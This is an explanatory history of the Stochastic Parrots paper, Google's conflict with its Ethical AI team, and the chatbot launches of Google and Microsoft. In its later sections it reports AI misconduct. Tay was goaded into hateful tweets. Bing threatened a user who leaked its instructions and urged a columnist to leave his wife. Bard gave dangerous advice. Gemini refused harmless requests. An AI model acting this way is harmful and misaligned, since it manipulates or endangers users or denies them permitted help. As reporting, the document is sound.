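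Goldberg also called the paper politically one-sided. He thought it assumed that a model should reflect the world as the paper's authors would like it to be, but a model that reflects how people really write is also useful. A historian may want to study the prejudices in old newspapers, and a program trained on text without slurs cannot detect them. He would often rather block offensive text in the finished product than remove it from the model. Some readers replied that the paper only describes what happens *if* a model produces such text for the public, and Goldberg accepted that he would have little to object to on that reading. Li and colleagues later found that toxic training text can make toxicity easier to remove, which supports his approach.

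Another reader saw a risk in small, hand-picked datasets. A well-known set of 1,000 German credit records can contain almost no information about the country's 60,000 or so Sorbs, a Slavic minority. The people who choose the data also bring their own prejudices. Bender and colleagues want to include neglected groups deliberately, but this would help only the groups that the curators think of.

### How the claims have aged

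The claim about understanding has held up worst. In a 2020 paper that the Stochastic Parrots argument relies on, Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no pure language model could complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". Models now do such sums easily, along with far harder mathematics. The worry that building larger models was a dead end has held up no better.

The label has outlasted these predictions. In *Stochastic Parrots* (2026), Bender describes following the label's use on social media since the paper came out. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the label combines several claims, so people keep using it after some have been refuted.

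Mitchell now defends a narrower position. In *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), she writes that people associate fluent language with intelligence and wrongly conclude that a fluent model must be intelligent. She also distinguishes language models from the larger "AI systems" built around them, which she doesn't call parrots. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* accepts that the 2021 paper warns against treating models as human, but disputes that the phrase "stochastic parrot" was originally such a warning. Mitchell is right that fluency alone proves little, but the case for current models' abilities rests on problems they have solved, which her argument doesn't address. If people still hold that models understand nothing, whatever they solve, their sense of "understand" no longer predicts what a model can do.

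Bender and colleagues also underestimated how much a company can change a model after pretraining. They mention fine-tuning only briefly, saying it could "perhaps" help models keep up with social change. A year later, OpenAI showed with InstructGPT how much cheap fine-tuning could change a model's output. Bad training data still affects what a chatbot writes but no longer determines it.

The warnings about data have held up much better, and companies have largely ignored the advice to collect less of it. At about four characters per token, GPT-6 Astra's training text is at least 40 terabytes, more than 50 times the largest dataset listed in the 2021 paper. In her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024, *Oversight of AI* (Mitchell, 2024), Mitchell still listed data curation, foresight and transparency among the gaps in the industry's approach. Documenting trillions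 of tokens in full would be expensive, but a company that runs a filter can easily count what it removes and publish the number. OpenAI did not do this for GPT-6 Astra.

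## Google's dispute with its Ethical AI team, 2020 to 2021

The Google researchers who worked on the Stochastic Parrots paper belonged to the company's Ethical AI team, about a dozen people who studied the social harms of AI. In November 2020 Google ordered them to withdraw the paper or take their names off it. By February 2021 the team had lost both its leaders. Gebru, one of the two, says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. Several emails about the dispute have since become public, but it is still unclear who decided to block the paper, or why.

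### How the team worked

Mitchell moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016 and formed the team a year later, after two colleagues asked her to manage them. The team "wasn't started because Google was feeling particularly magnanimous", team member Alex Hanna said in *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, a 2021 Bloomberg article that draws on more than a dozen current and former employees and academics. Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018, already well known for a study of commercial software that guessed people's gender from photos and was often wrong about Black women.

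The team mainly did research, but Mitchell also wanted it to improve Google's products, which meant winning over the engineers who built them. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), Simonite describes one success, involving Smart Reply, a Gmail feature that suggests short answers to emails. If a message mentioned an engineer, the feature tended to suggest "he". A member of the team had a quiet chat with an engineer on the project, and after more conversations Google stopped Smart Reply from using gendered pronouns.

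In January 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and seven others introduced Model Cards, short documents that describe the conditions in which a model works well or badly. Google's cloud division adopted them to tell the public how well its face detection performed on different kinds of images. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service to recognizing public figures and offer it only to vetted media companies. Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any use, so Google was giving up possible revenue.

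But the team depended on goodwill. Product groups that wanted a safeguard often had no engineers to spare for it, and Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself. She told Simonite that in her early years at Google people "really appreciated what I was saying, and then nothing happened". Google's leaders still cited the team's work in public. At an October 2019 press event for BERT, the language model that Google was adding to its search engine, a reporter asked whether the model would pick up sexist language. Dean answered that Google checked for this in all its machine-learning launches, and mentioned the work of people like Mitchell and Gebru.

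The team had more trouble when it wanted to examine the company's own technology. In the spring of 2020, Gebru planned to use public data from Waymo, Google's sister company that develops self-driving cars, to study whether its system detected pedestrians of all skin tones equally well. Google's lawyers asked her team to speak to Waymo first, and the talks went on for months, according to Bloomberg. Waymo said it wanted any conclusions to be "reliable, meaningful and accurate". The study went ahead after Gebru's exit, but Waymo kept the right to decide whether the researchers could publish it.

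### The review of "sensitive topics"

Google had long checked its scientists' papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets. In June 2020, it added another round of review, according to three employees quoted in Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Researchers now had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before studying any of dozens of subjects, including China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Google explained on an internal web page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

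Google's review of research papers went beyond a reasonable check for legal risk. Reuters found at least three cases in which Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper dealt with software that recommends content, as YouTube does. The draft warned that such software could spread disinformation and lead to political polarization. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The published version states that the software can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The authors also removed all references to Google products.

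In another of the papers, researchers reported that a language model can repeat personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. They exchanged more than 100 emails with Google's reviewers and cut a passage on how this might break copyright or European privacy law before Google let them publish. Simonite reports that Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained to colleagues about lawyers' changes to what was apparently the same paper. He wrote that the lawyers had played down the problems and removed mentions of Google's own technology, and compared this to "Big Brother stepping in". Google therefore allowed researchers to publish problems with language models in general, but readers learned less about what those problems meant for Google.

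Reuters could not establish whether the Stochastic Parrots paper went through this review, so the rules show only how Google treated comparable research that year.

### From the September meeting to December 2

In September 2020 about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of language models. Two of the company's other responsible AI teams attended, but nobody had invited the Ethical AI team. A product manager led the discussion of ethics. That month Gebru wrote to Bender, and they agreed to write a paper together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three more members of the Ethical AI team.

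In a performance review that year, Dean encouraged Gebru to help other groups develop language models in line with Google's AI principles. When she told him about the draft, he replied that it wasn't his area but that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She also told the communications department about it. According to Vice, the authors entered the paper in Google's approval system on October 7 and received approval the next day. They then submitted it to a conference on fairness in computing.

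On the afternoon of November 19, Gebru was called to a meeting with Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, at about two hours' notice. Kacholia told her that by November 27, the day after Thanksgiving, she had to retract the paper or remove the names of all five Google authors. By Gebru's account, Kacholia said that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about their reasons.

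Kacholia then gave Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, a list of the paper's supposed faults and told him to read it to her but not to send it. Bengio read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's memory and the notes she took at the time, the reviewers complained that the paper treated its subjects "casually" and painted too bleak a picture. They also claimed that Google had "engineered" all its uses of language models to avoid the dangers the paper described. They suggested no specific edits.

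Gebru spent the rest of the holiday on a six-page reply, which she titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she still didn't know who the critics were. She sent it on Friday with a note asking for "further conversation rather than just further orders", as she told MIT Technology Review (2020). On Monday Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

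The next day, December 1, Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, once she had made sure her team could cope. The other went to Brain Women and Allies, a mailing list at Google Brain, her team's AI lab. In it, she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told her colleagues that their work on diversity documents was pointless.

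Gebru was on a road trip in Texas the following evening when someone she managed messaged her, "You resigned??" Google had already shut off her work account, but she found an email from Kacholia in her personal inbox. Kacholia turned down the conditions and wrote, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She added that parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

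### Gebru's email and Dean's, point by point

On December 3 Dean sent Google's research staff his own account. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes the full texts of his email and of Gebru's message to the mailing list. Gebru wrote her message before she lost her job, and mostly about diversity, so it does not cover some of the points in his. Her side of those points is in her tweets, her interviews and a letter that her supporters at Google published on December 7.

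Accounts differ on whether Gebru resigned or was fired. Dean wrote that she had set conditions for staying and said she would otherwise "leave Google and work on an end date", and that Google accepted "her decision to resign". Gebru described nearly the same message in tweets quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*. She had written that if Google could not meet her conditions, "then I can work on a last date", and she wanted to discuss it after her vacation. Mitchell, who had received a copy of the message, tweeted that Gebru "didn't even mention resignation", according to The Next Web.

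The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts. Gebru said she would leave if Google didn't meet her conditions, and Google had every right to refuse. But she proposed to leave later, on a date to be settled, and Google removed her the next day. Kacholia conceded this when she wrote about the end coming "faster". She also criticized Gebru's conduct as a manager, which would have been irrelevant if Google had only been accepting a resignation. Dean didn't mention that criticism when he explained the departure to staff. "Fired" is the better word for what happened on December 2, although Gebru had put her own job at stake. Vice reported that California law treats workers as fired if they give a resignation date and the employer ends the job immediately. Gebru hadn't named a date, so that rule may not fit her case exactly.

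Dean wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper for review one day before the conference deadline, when Google requires two weeks, and had not waited for the reviewers. The dates confirm the one-day notice. Gebru's supporters replied that hardly anyone followed the two-week rule. By their figures, most approvals at Google came right before a deadline and 41% came after it. Several researchers also told Bloomberg that Google enforced the rule unevenly.

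Dean wrote that the paper "was approved for submission and submitted", which hid the important fact that people at Google had approved it. Bengio was one of them, according to the supporters' letter, which VentureBeat (2020) reported. Nearly 30 colleagues had looked at the draft. Gebru wrote in her email that the policy and public relations staff had known of the project before she started writing, and that in two months they had only asked her for updates. If Google needed more time in late November, the authors could still revise the text for more than a month.

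Dean wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because of gaps in its coverage of energy and bias. Even where his criticism was fair, the usual response to such gaps is to ask for additions. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she had sought comments from people who build large models and from people likely to disagree with her, and that she planned to revise the paper in response. The conference's reviewers accepted it.

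Dean also wrote that the authors "were given feedback about why". In her email, Gebru described a confidential document that her manager could only read aloud to her, and her supporters wrote that the authors received nothing in writing and had no chance to make changes. According to Simonite, Google said managers feared she would spread the feedback around the company. The secrecy also hurt Google. If it really had engineered its products to avoid the dangers of language models, the details would have been the best answer to the paper, and Gebru could have added them.

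Dean said that Gebru had told hundreds of colleagues to stop work on "critical DEI programs", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. She had told them to stop writing documents, which is narrower, though she was also scornful of the programs. She complained that managers had no incentive to change. According to her, about 14% of the people the organization hired that year were women, compared with 39% of those Bengio hired, though he had nothing to gain from it. She advised her colleagues to focus on holding leaders accountable and to look for outside pressure, for example from Congress. A company might well object to a manager giving such advice, but her argument about incentives applies to the safety of language models as much as to hiring.

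### The protest and Mitchell's dismissal

The day after Gebru's exit, Google Walkout for Real Change, a staff group that organized a worldwide walkout in 2018, published a petition accusing the company of "unprecedented research censorship". By December 15, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed it. Some academics began refusing to review Google's papers. Google contributed more papers to AI conferences than anyone else, and reviewers work for free, so a wide boycott could have hurt the company.

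Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to all staff on December 9. He apologized that Gebru's departure had led some of them "to question their place at Google", and he promised to look into what had happened. He called it neither a firing nor a resignation, The Week (2020) noted. Gebru replied that he had offered "no plans for accountability", according to Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020). She thought he regretted how events had unfolded but not what Google had done to her.

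A week later the Ethical AI team sent Pichai its demands: a more senior job for Gebru, apologies from Dean and Kacholia, a new reporting line without Kacholia, and a public commitment to academic integrity. The team wrote that its research had to be able to "contest the company's short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas" (quoted in Fortune, 2020). Google did not bring Gebru back.

Mitchell believed sexism and racism contributed to Gebru's removal. According to Simonite's sources, she wrote a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she was sending old emails between herself and Gebru to a personal account. Google locked her out of its systems in January 2021 and fired her on February 19. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential business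 documents and other employees' private data. Her lawyers said the firing came after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity".

Copying company files to a private account is a normal reason for dismissal, and her side has not really denied that she copied some. But people who expect a dispute with their employer also have a reason to keep evidence. Outsiders don't know what was in the files, so they can't tell whether Google would have fired someone else for the same thing. The dismissal concerned documents about the workplace, so it is weak evidence that Google was suppressing research on language models. It still had a large effect on that research because it left the team without a leader.

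David Baker, a director with 16 years at Google, resigned over the treatment of Gebru. Bengio resigned in April and went to Apple. The fairness conference dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, an academic in Canada, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. Nine Democratic members of Congress wrote to Pichai to ask about his commitment to preventing harm from AI. The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees founded in January 2021, named Gebru's dismissal among its reasons for forming, according to VentureBeat.

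### Why Google acted as it did

In two weeks, Google decided first to block the paper and then to remove Gebru. The two decisions may have had different causes.

Many of Gebru's supporters believed that Google was protecting its income. BERT helped run the search engine, which had brought in $26.3 billion in the latest quarter, and the paper mentions BERT more than a dozen times. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute in New York, told Vice there was "no question" that Google had used censorship to retaliate against Gebru, but she was inferring this from outside, having left Google in 2019. An employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. The best documents on this point are internal messages that Reuters obtained, but they concern other papers. For the Stochastic Parrots paper, the main evidence is Gebru's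 memory that product leaders had objected and her notes on the claim that Google's own uses were safe.

The order also gave the five Google researchers the option of taking their names off the paper. Bender could then still have published it with every warning in it, so Google can't have expected to keep the argument secret. It may have wanted to avoid appearing to endorse criticism of a technology it was selling. That is still a commercial motive, but a more limited one than the cover-up some critics described.

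Others suspected a turf war, in which responsible AI teams with closer ties to the product groups resented Gebru's work on language models. This explanation is almost entirely guesswork. Two of those teams were at the September meeting and hers was not, but that also fits several other theories equally well, and nobody has produced a message in which a rival team asked Google to stop the paper.

There is much more evidence of conflict over diversity and conduct. In late 2018 Gebru and a colleague reported that a man in Dean's division faced accusations of sexual harassment at another institution. According to Bloomberg, Dean put the man in charge of a major new project about a month later and fired him only in July 2019, for "leadership issues". Google says it began to investigate as soon as it received the reports. When the man threatened to sue, Google's lawyers advised the two women to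 find their own lawyers. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that when she was about to become a manager, Bengio had to pass on a question from his superiors: "Does she know that she can get fired for things?"

Some colleagues found Gebru hard to work with. One told Simonite that her behavior was "very far outside the norm" and recalled a quarrel on a mailing list in the summer of 2020. After a man praised a new system for generating text, Gebru warned that such systems sometimes write racist and sexist language. The others carried on without mentioning her warning, and she accused them of ignoring her. The colleague believed that people began to avoid certain technical subjects for fear of being drawn into such arguments. Gebru says the argument was heated but useful. Her conduct here is hard to separate from her warnings, because the quarrel began when her colleagues passed over what she had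 said about toxic text.

Gebru guessed, in NPR's *Google Researcher Discusses Departure* (2020), that managers "had been looking for a reason to terminate me", partly because she spoke up and partly because of the papers she wanted to write. Dean's record doesn't fit this explanation well. He had recruited her and helped her get a promotion in 2020, and she said she couldn't imagine him starting the process.

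The last possibility is that Google handled an ordinary review badly. Other researchers at Google say that managers often object to papers on AI and that authors can usually work through the objections. Dean said in December that Google was improving its reviews because too many checks "can become cumbersome". Incompetence would explain why the intervention came late and why Bengio had to read the document aloud, but not why Kacholia twice insisted on withdrawal when the authors were offering to revise.

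Gebru's conduct best explains the speed of her exit, because Kacholia gave it as a reason in writing the day after Gebru's email to the mailing list. It can't directly explain the order to withdraw the paper, which came 12 days before that email. Commercial caution is a more likely reason for that order, since Google was softening other papers about its technology in the same months, but this is an inference. Only the people Kacholia and Dean consulted could settle the question, and Google declined to name them to Gebru.

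### New rules and a bigger team

In February 2021 Google put Marian Croak, a Black engineering executive who had shown an interest in Gebru's draft, in charge of most of its responsible AI staff. It fired Mitchell the day after announcing the appointment. Dean told employees that the promised inquiry was over and that he was sorry Google had not handled the matter "with more sensitivity". Progress on diversity would now count in top executives' performance reviews, which partly addressed the complaint in Gebru's email that leaders had no incentive to improve.

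Google formalized the kind of control over research that Gebru had objected to. Papers on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other specialists. Bloomberg reported that Dean gave the legal department a permanent role in such reviews and told the ethics researchers to offer solutions when they raised problems. Google said he expected them to discuss existing remedies, not to invent new ones. This is a fair standard for a scientific paper, and it matches the stronger of his objections to the Stochastic Parrots draft. But even under clearer rules, a product team that reviews research on its own product has an interest in the result.

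In May 2021 Croak told a Wall Street Journal event that Google would also double her team to 200 researchers over the next few years. That figure is hard to compare with a spokesman's statement that spring that "hundreds of people" already worked on responsible AI, which must have included many employees outside her team. Google does not appear to have published a later headcount on the same basis, so outsiders cannot tell whether it kept the promise. In 2024 Google moved the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind, the unit that builds its main models. The move put them closer to the engineers whose work they were supposed to check, which could give them more influence or less independence.

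Even a verified doubling of staff would not have been enough. The Ethical AI team had achieved its successes with about a dozen people. It lacked engineers to carry out its proposals, a reliable place in the meetings where Google planned its language models, and the freedom to publish when persuasion failed. Gebru told Bloomberg that the team sometimes published a paper outside Google because the attention it drew would "change things internally". After February 2021, product teams and lawyers had more say over publication.

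### Gebru's later account

Gebru went on to found the Distributed AI Research Institute, an independent research organization. Asked in a June 2026 interview what American science should change, she said that funding "needs to come from a different place" than corporations or the military (Satyanarayana, *Timnit Gebru*, 2026). She had reached a similar view within two weeks of leaving Google, though she told MIT Technology Review then that companies should still employ ethics researchers, with legal protection for whistleblowers. In an October interview after she received the Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize for work on social and environmental problems, she accused the heads of AI companies of lobbying for "self-policing" so that existing laws would not apply to them (Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026).

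Gebru's memoir is not out yet. Verso's British edition, *Deep Unlearning*, is due on March 2, 2027. Verso describes her exit as a "high-profile firing" for co-authoring the Stochastic Parrots paper. On her social media profile, she writes that Google fired her both for writing about the dangers of large language models and for "raising awareness about workplace discrimination". In December 2020, she told MIT Technology Review that she didn't think the outcome was "just about this paper" and that she was still trying to work out what had happened.

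## Google and Microsoft release chatbots, 2021 to 2024

In May 2021, three months after firing Mitchell, Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA, which it then kept from the public for more than a year. Withholding a model is the most complete safeguard a company has, and Google gave up that safeguard within four months of ChatGPT's release. Google had been afraid to release a chatbot partly because of its own experience and partly because of an experiment that Microsoft ran in 2016.

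### What companies learned from Tay

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft's research arm and its Bing team released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Tay imitated the people who wrote to it, and some deliberately fed it abuse. They got it to call for a race war, suggest that Hitler was right and tweet "Jews did 9/11", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Microsoft took Tay down in less than a day. By March 25 its head of research, Peter Lee, had apologized for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016).

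Missteps such as Tay made the largest companies reluctant to release their most advanced models, according to Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty*. Start-ups had less money and reputation to lose, which helps explain why OpenAI released a popular chatbot before Google did.

Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, said Tay had taught his company that "we need to really get serious about responsible A.I. safety and ethics". He said this work had reduced internal resistance when Microsoft wanted to launch a product built on OpenAI's models. Mollman (2023) took up this idea in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* and argued that Tay's failure had helped Microsoft get ahead. But Scott's interview, with the podcast Hard Fork, came out three days after the new Bing launched, and the chatbot's behavior over the following week made his confidence look premature.

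### Why Google held LaMDA back

Google had technical reasons to be cautious. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) described three versions of Google's LaMDA chatbot, the largest with 137 billion parameters. Larger versions gave more sensible and interesting replies, but without fine-tuning they were hardly any safer. The researchers had expected this because the training text contained both safe and unsafe examples.

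Google paid crowdworkers to hold about 8,000 conversations with its chatbot LaMDA. Some were ordinary chats, some touched on sensitive topics, and in others the workers tried to make the chatbot misbehave. Other workers checked each reply against a list of safety objectives based on Google's AI principles. A reply passed if, for every objective, at least two of three raters saw no violation.

Google trained LaMDA to predict these ratings for its own drafts and discard drafts that scored too low. This resembles the output filter DeepMind tested in 2021, but DeepMind trained its classifier on online comments, while Google used conversations with LaMDA itself.

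The researchers also trained LaMDA to look things up. In one example, a user asks about the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. LaMDA's first draft includes the claim that she inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, although her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. The model searches for both names, finds no support for the claim and replaces it with a fact about her training in Japanese flower arrangement before showing the user a reply.

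These methods helped a great deal but left many errors. People could find a known source for only 73.2% of the replies that made factual claims. The researchers wrote that on both safety and sourcing, their models were "still far from the crowdworkers' performance". The safety test used conversations in which people were trying to provoke the chatbot, so ordinary users would probably have seen fewer bad replies. But Tay had shown that some members of the public would also try to provoke a chatbot.

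In August 2022 Google let the public try a limited version of LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen, which allowed only structured scenarios. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 and had more than a million users within five days. At a staff meeting in December, Google employees asked whether the company was losing its competitive edge. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, which relies on CNBC's account of the meeting, reports that Pichai and Dean defended the company's caution, saying a chatbot's mistakes could damage trust in Google's other products. Dean mentioned bias, toxicity and such models' tendency to "make stuff up", and said it was "super important we get this right".

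Google also had commercial reasons to wait. A chatbot's single answer has much less room for advertisements than a search page. Google might also be liable for harmful or plagiarized answers that came directly from the company. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, employees had proposed adding chat to search for years, and some were frustrated that fear of bad publicity kept new technology from becoming a product. Gebru thought Google had no business reason strong enough to risk its reputation.

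Before ChatGPT, Google had reason to keep LaMDA private whether it cared more about users or profit, so its restraint is weak evidence of which mattered more. In *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Brin, Google's co-founder, told a Stanford audience that the company had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He counted this as a mistake, along with spending too little on computing power.

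Pichai gave a milder account in October 2025, saying that the chatbot "still had a lot of issues" but that Google would probably have launched it "a few months down the line" anyway, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. Blake Lemoine, the former engineer who came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, also said Google had planned a full release for the end of 2022. If they are right, ChatGPT brought the launch forward by months at most.

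But Pichai also said that after ChatGPT appeared he "knew the window had shifted". A million people had shown that they would use a chatbot that made mistakes. Releasing one would therefore probably do less damage to Google's reputation than before, and waiting had become riskier because ChatGPT might draw people away from search.

### Staff warnings before Bard

Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022. They also proposed a "green lane" to shorten the review of potential harms, according to a New York Times report cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The main account of what followed is a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and statements from 18 current and former workers. Insurance Journal published it in April as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

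That December, Google's AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, called a meeting of the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles. Google scores its products in several categories before release. Gennai said that some categories, such as child safety, still required a score of 100%, but that products might launch with a score of "80, 85 percent, or something" on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. It isn't clear what an 80% score means in practice, but the remark shows that a senior manager was prepared to accept more bias to release products faster.

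Google was preparing a chatbot called Bard, at first on a version of LaMDA. In February an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or plainly wrong. Shortly before the launch, Google asked staff to test the chatbot. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave instructions for landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third wrote that its scuba diving advice "would likely result in serious injury or death".

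In March, members of Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled them. Google opened Bard to the public soon afterward as an "experiment". Employees said the company's leaders thought people might forgive a product's faults if it was called an experiment.

Gennai replied that the decision had not been hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved a limited launch with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. A Google spokesman said responsible AI remained a top priority and the company was still investing in the teams working on it. The responsible AI team had lost at least three people in the January layoffs, including its head of governance and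 programs.

Gennai and her critics agree that reviewers raised risks and that Google launched Bard after hearing about them. They disagree about whether she set aside the reviewers' conclusion or passed the decision to people above her. Either way, the reviewers could not stop the release. Two employees said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, with a few exceptions such as biometrics, children's products and some cloud deals.

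The staff tests are weaker evidence about Bard itself, because they are individual answers, mostly false or dangerous rather than hateful, and don't show how often the chatbot failed or whether ChatGPT did better. Some employees believed that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Others had long argued that public feedback would improve the technology faster.

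Pressure from ChatGPT better explains Google's change of policy than a sudden improvement in the technology. Pichai rejected the idea that Google was simply racing its competitors, writing in the Financial Times in May 2023 that "building AI responsibly is the only race that really matters" (quoted by PYMNTS). Three months of extra safeguards may have helped, but LaMDA had already been through careful safety research, and Google still hadn't considered it ready for a full release.

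### Bing's hostile conversations

Microsoft had more to gain from moving first. It told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. On February 7, 2023, it launched a new version of Bing with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Synthedia's *11 Things to Know and 2 Questions About Microsoft's New Bing* highlighted a remark by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that "the race starts today". He also said he wanted Google to "come out and show that they can dance".

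Google announced Bard that same week, and the chatbot made a factual error in the promotional material. The company lost about $100 billion in market value. Microsoft's demonstration had also contained errors, as OnMSFT (2023) reported on February 14. Three days later, the same site covered an analyst who expected Microsoft's shares to rise by 15% despite the problems. Google had most of the search market and Bing was a distant second, so a false answer threatened Google more. That supports what Pichai and Dean had said about reputation. But investors were also worried that Google was falling behind, so the error wasn't the only cause of the loss.

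In November 2022, before the new Bing launched, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that a test chatbot named Sydney was rude and insulting. Outsiders don't know whether anyone responsible for the launch saw the complaint. In February 2023 the new Bing, which sometimes called itself Sydney, told a German student who had published its confidential instructions that he was a threat to it. In a conversation of about two hours, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

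Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, gave two reasons for such behavior. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also tended to copy the user's tone. Both are plausible, since a long, hostile conversation makes another hostile line more likely. Microsoft wrote that this took "a lot of prompting so most of you won't run into it" and that 71% of the ratings for Bing's answers were positive.

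On February 17, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, each a question and its reply. Within days it raised the limit to six. It also let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" replies.

Microsoft could have started with a cap on the length of conversations, since a cap needs no retraining. But a short limit would stop everyone from using long chats for what the company called "social entertainment". Microsoft imposed one despite this drawback once the hostile transcripts had appeared in the press.

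Microsoft defended the early release by saying that a chatbot can't be perfected "solely in the lab". It had described the launch as a limited preview that would supply "critical feedback" (Microsoft, 2023), and in May it said that responsible AI had been central to the product from the beginning (Microsoft, 2023). Public use does reveal situations that testers miss, but a few employees could have found this particular fault by talking to Bing for two hours.

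Google's published tests might also have missed what happens after 15 questions, because the conversations its researchers collected to make LaMDA safer lasted only five to ten turns. The conversations they collected to make it more interesting lasted 14 to 30.

The bad publicity doesn't seem to have hurt Bing much. In March Microsoft announced that Bing had 100 million daily users, a third of them new since the relaunch.

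### Microsoft closes its ethics and society team

In March 2023, Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team as part of a company-wide layoff of 10,000 people. The team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. Platformer reported that it had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganization in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and most of the others moved to different parts of Microsoft. The remaining employees learned on a video call on March 6 that their team would close.

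Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting held after the October cut. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that pressure from Scott and Nadella to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high". An employee asked him to reconsider, citing the harm Microsoft had done to society. "I don't think I will," he replied, because "the pressures remain the same". He also said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear.

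The reorganization shrank the team about a month before ChatGPT's release, so Microsoft was not reacting to ChatGPT's success. Its leaders already wanted to get OpenAI's models out ahead of competitors. In the recording, Montgomery gave the pressure for speed as the reason for moving responsible AI staff, which is unusually direct evidence that competition influenced the decision.

Microsoft said its overall investment in this work was growing. It said that over six years it had added people in its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, who were accountable for applying those rules. Microsoft gave no totals, so outsiders can't compare this growth with the loss of about 30 people. Platformer counted three groups that still worked on AI risks after the closure. As with Google's responsible AI staff, moving specialists closer to the product can give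 them more influence but less independence. A former employee said designers often didn't know how to apply the central office's principles until the closed team showed them.

In 2022 the team warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which turns written descriptions into pictures, could copy living artists' styles so closely that the results were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team also appealed to the company's self-interest, warning that artists' complaints would damage "Microsoft's brand". It proposed blocking prompts that named living artists and creating a marketplace for the work of artists whose names people searched for. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in a few countries without adopting either idea. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the memo.

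The closure came about three weeks after Bing's hostile conversations, so it can't have caused them. The October cut might have contributed, since the seven remaining team members said they found it hard to carry out their plans, but Platformer's report doesn't establish whether they helped test the chatbot.

### Gemini's false historical images

Google embarrassed itself in a different way in early 2024 by applying a correction too broadly. Around the start of February, it let its chatbot Bard create pictures of people. It renamed Bard as Gemini on February 8, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). Users soon posted images of racially diverse Nazis and complained that Gemini struggled to produce images of white people. Google turned off images of people on February 22, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got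 it wrong'*.

The next day Google published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. In it, Raghavan (2024) wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as historical scenes. Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

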